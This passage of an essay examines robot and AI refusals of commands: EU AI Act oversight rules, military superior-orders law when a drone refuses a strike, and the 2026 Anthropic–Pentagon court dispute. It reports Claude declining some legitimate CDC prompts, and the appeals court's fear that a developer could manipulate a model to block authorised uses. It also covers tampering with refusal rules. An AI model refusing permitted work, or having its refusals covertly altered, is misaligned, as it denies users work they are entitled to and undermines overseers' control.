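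The same amendment exempted machinery, which would normally include a household robot that fetches and carries, from most of the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, such products are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

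A powered wheelchair is usually a medical device, and medical devices stay under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules cover a device if its AI is a safety component and the device needs an outside assessment. Two robots that refuse the same command could therefore fall under different laws.

The high-risk rules require human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment changed only the date of this requirement for the listed uses. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to stop it and to override or reverse its output. A refusal is arguably an output, so a robot whose refusals nobody could reverse would be hard to reconcile with this article.

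Article 14 of the AI Act supports human override, but the person with that power may not be the user. The organisation that deploys the system chooses who oversees it, and in a care home this might be the manager. The manager could then reverse a robot's refusal to bring a resident her cigarettes, while the resident could not. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so its oversight rules do not apply to the drone.

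### A sergeant, a captain and a drone's warning

A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can sometimes avoid punishment because a superior gave it. In Australia, according to Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, this superior-orders defence covers soldiers who did not know the order was unlawful and could not reasonably have known. They may presume an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and comes from a superior acting within his or her professional competence. If an order is ambiguous, they must ask for clarification.

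The defence depends on what the soldier knew, which a drone's refusal can change. Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to have a drone strike a building. The drone refuses and reports civilians inside, and the captain tells the sergeant to override it. The sergeant might reasonably have taken the building for a military target before the report, but now he has a reason to question the order. The captain may have a good answer, for example that a patrol watched the families leave an hour ago. If the captain has no answer and the sergeant fires anyway, the sergeant will find it much harder to claim that he could not have known.

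An army that fields a drone with a record of false refusals may make its own soldiers harder to hold responsible for overruling it. If the drone had already reported civilians in nine empty buildings that week, a court might accept that a sergeant reasonably took the tenth report for another mistake.

The opposite danger is that soldiers treat a drone's failure to refuse an order as legal clearance. Walker-Munro wants military personnel to be able to question an autonomous system's output and check it against observations from the ground, aircraft or satellites. He thinks past reliability does not guarantee future performance. By that standard, an officer who bombs a school cannot defend the decision merely by saying that the drone did not refuse.

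If the drone wrongly refuses and soldiers die because the strike never came, neither the captain nor the sergeant has done anything wrong. The people who approved the drone should then be held responsible, whether they knew how often it wrongly refused or never found out. They also share responsibility if the drone fails to recognize an obvious hospital, but their approval does not excuse an officer who knew the hospital was there.

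### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Whoever writes the rules for when a machine may refuse gains power over its users. A developer can limit what an army does with its product, and an army that writes the rules can remove limits its soldiers might have wanted. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, went to court after disagreeing about such limits.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare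 reliably, and that dropping the limits would contradict the company's values.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage.

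The two limits existed only in the contract, and Claude had not refused a military order. Anthropic could neither enforce the limits technically nor see how the department was using the model. An officer could have broken the agreement and gone ahead, which would be impossible if the model's refusal were final. According to the court order, Claude did decline some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

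Two courts heard the dispute under different laws and reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"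 (ABC News (2026), *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

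### Should a developer be able to limit an army?

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it. Another argument for letting the state decide is that voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. However, a developer may know better than any general how its model fails. Few people would call it a veto if a missile's maker warned that its guidance system did not work in fog.

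Anthropic gave a technical reason and a moral reason for refusing. Independent testers could assess the technical reason by checking whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and the company's objection should weaken if it passes. The moral reason depends on whether a company may decline on principle to supply a weapon, which no test could settle. Companies generally can decline, and a state that dislikes this can buy elsewhere unless every capable supplier also refuses.

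The sides may have differed less in practice than their language suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department, which can lift limits it sets for itself, seems to have objected less to this limit than to a company setting it.

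Commanders can at least plan around a limit in the contract. A hidden refusal, or one that the developer adds after delivery, could surprise them in battle, which is close to what the appeals court's majority feared. Developers could address that fear by disclosing every built-in refusal before a sale and changing none later without the buyer's agreement. The state should also have to disclose the refusals it removes, at least to the lawyers who review its weapons, because otherwise nobody outside the chain of command would know that a safeguard had been removed.

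People who need assistance have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon. If an insurer chose a woman's wheelchair and the manufacturer later updates the software so that it refuses more commands, she may have no other chair to switch to. The case for disclosing such a change and getting the user's consent is at least as strong for her as for the Pentagon.

### Forged authority and tampering

Anyone who can pass as the authorised user can override a refusal. A nephew who knows his aunt's code could make her robot hand over her medicine, and the record would show that she had accepted liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar gap for software agents, where current systems can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not whether someone validly granted it the legal authority to do so. Likewise, a correct password does not show that an officer still commands the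 drone.

Someone could tamper with a robot's refusal rules. An owner might remove them to make the robot more obedient, and an enemy might add some so that a drone fails when its side needs it. In both cases, the result would look to the user like the robot's ordinary judgement.

Designers can limit the damage by making it easier to stop a robot than to force it to act. Any bystander should be able to stop a care robot that is crushing someone's hand, but only an authorised person should be able to make it continue. With weapons, however, both commands need strong checks, because an enemy who can stop a drone may be able to kill the soldiers it protects. An army could require two people for the gravest overrides. Manufacturers should keep the log of refusals and overrides where someone who tampers with the robot cannot rewrite it, since courts will rely on that log to decide who insisted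 on an override.

### Laws and records that would settle it

In Europe, the best opportunity to regulate refusals by household robots is in the requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation. These could make manufacturers publish what a robot refuses to do, which refusals the user can reverse, and how. They could also entitle the user, and not only the organisation that deploys the robot, to reverse a refusal that protects nobody else.

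Courts will have to decide how much liability passes to a user who overrides a robot's refusal. The most useful test case would involve a robot that gave a clear and correct warning, a competent user who overrode it, and a bystander who got hurt. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would let the bystander collect compensation before liability was settled. To give manufacturers a reason to avoid needless refusals too, regulators could require them to report how often users override their robots' refusals, and to fix any robot whose users are nearly always right to do so.

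For weapons, a further ruling in the Anthropic case may decide whether the Pentagon can blacklist a supplier over the limits it sets, but not whether a drone should be able to refuse an officer. The United Nations expert group could address that question in the instrument it is due to draft in 2027 and 2028. Without waiting for that instrument, states could use their military manuals to require any officer who overrides a drone's refusal to record their name, the drone's stated reason and the evidence against that reason. The manuals could also tell military courts to treat the refusal as a warning that the officer received.
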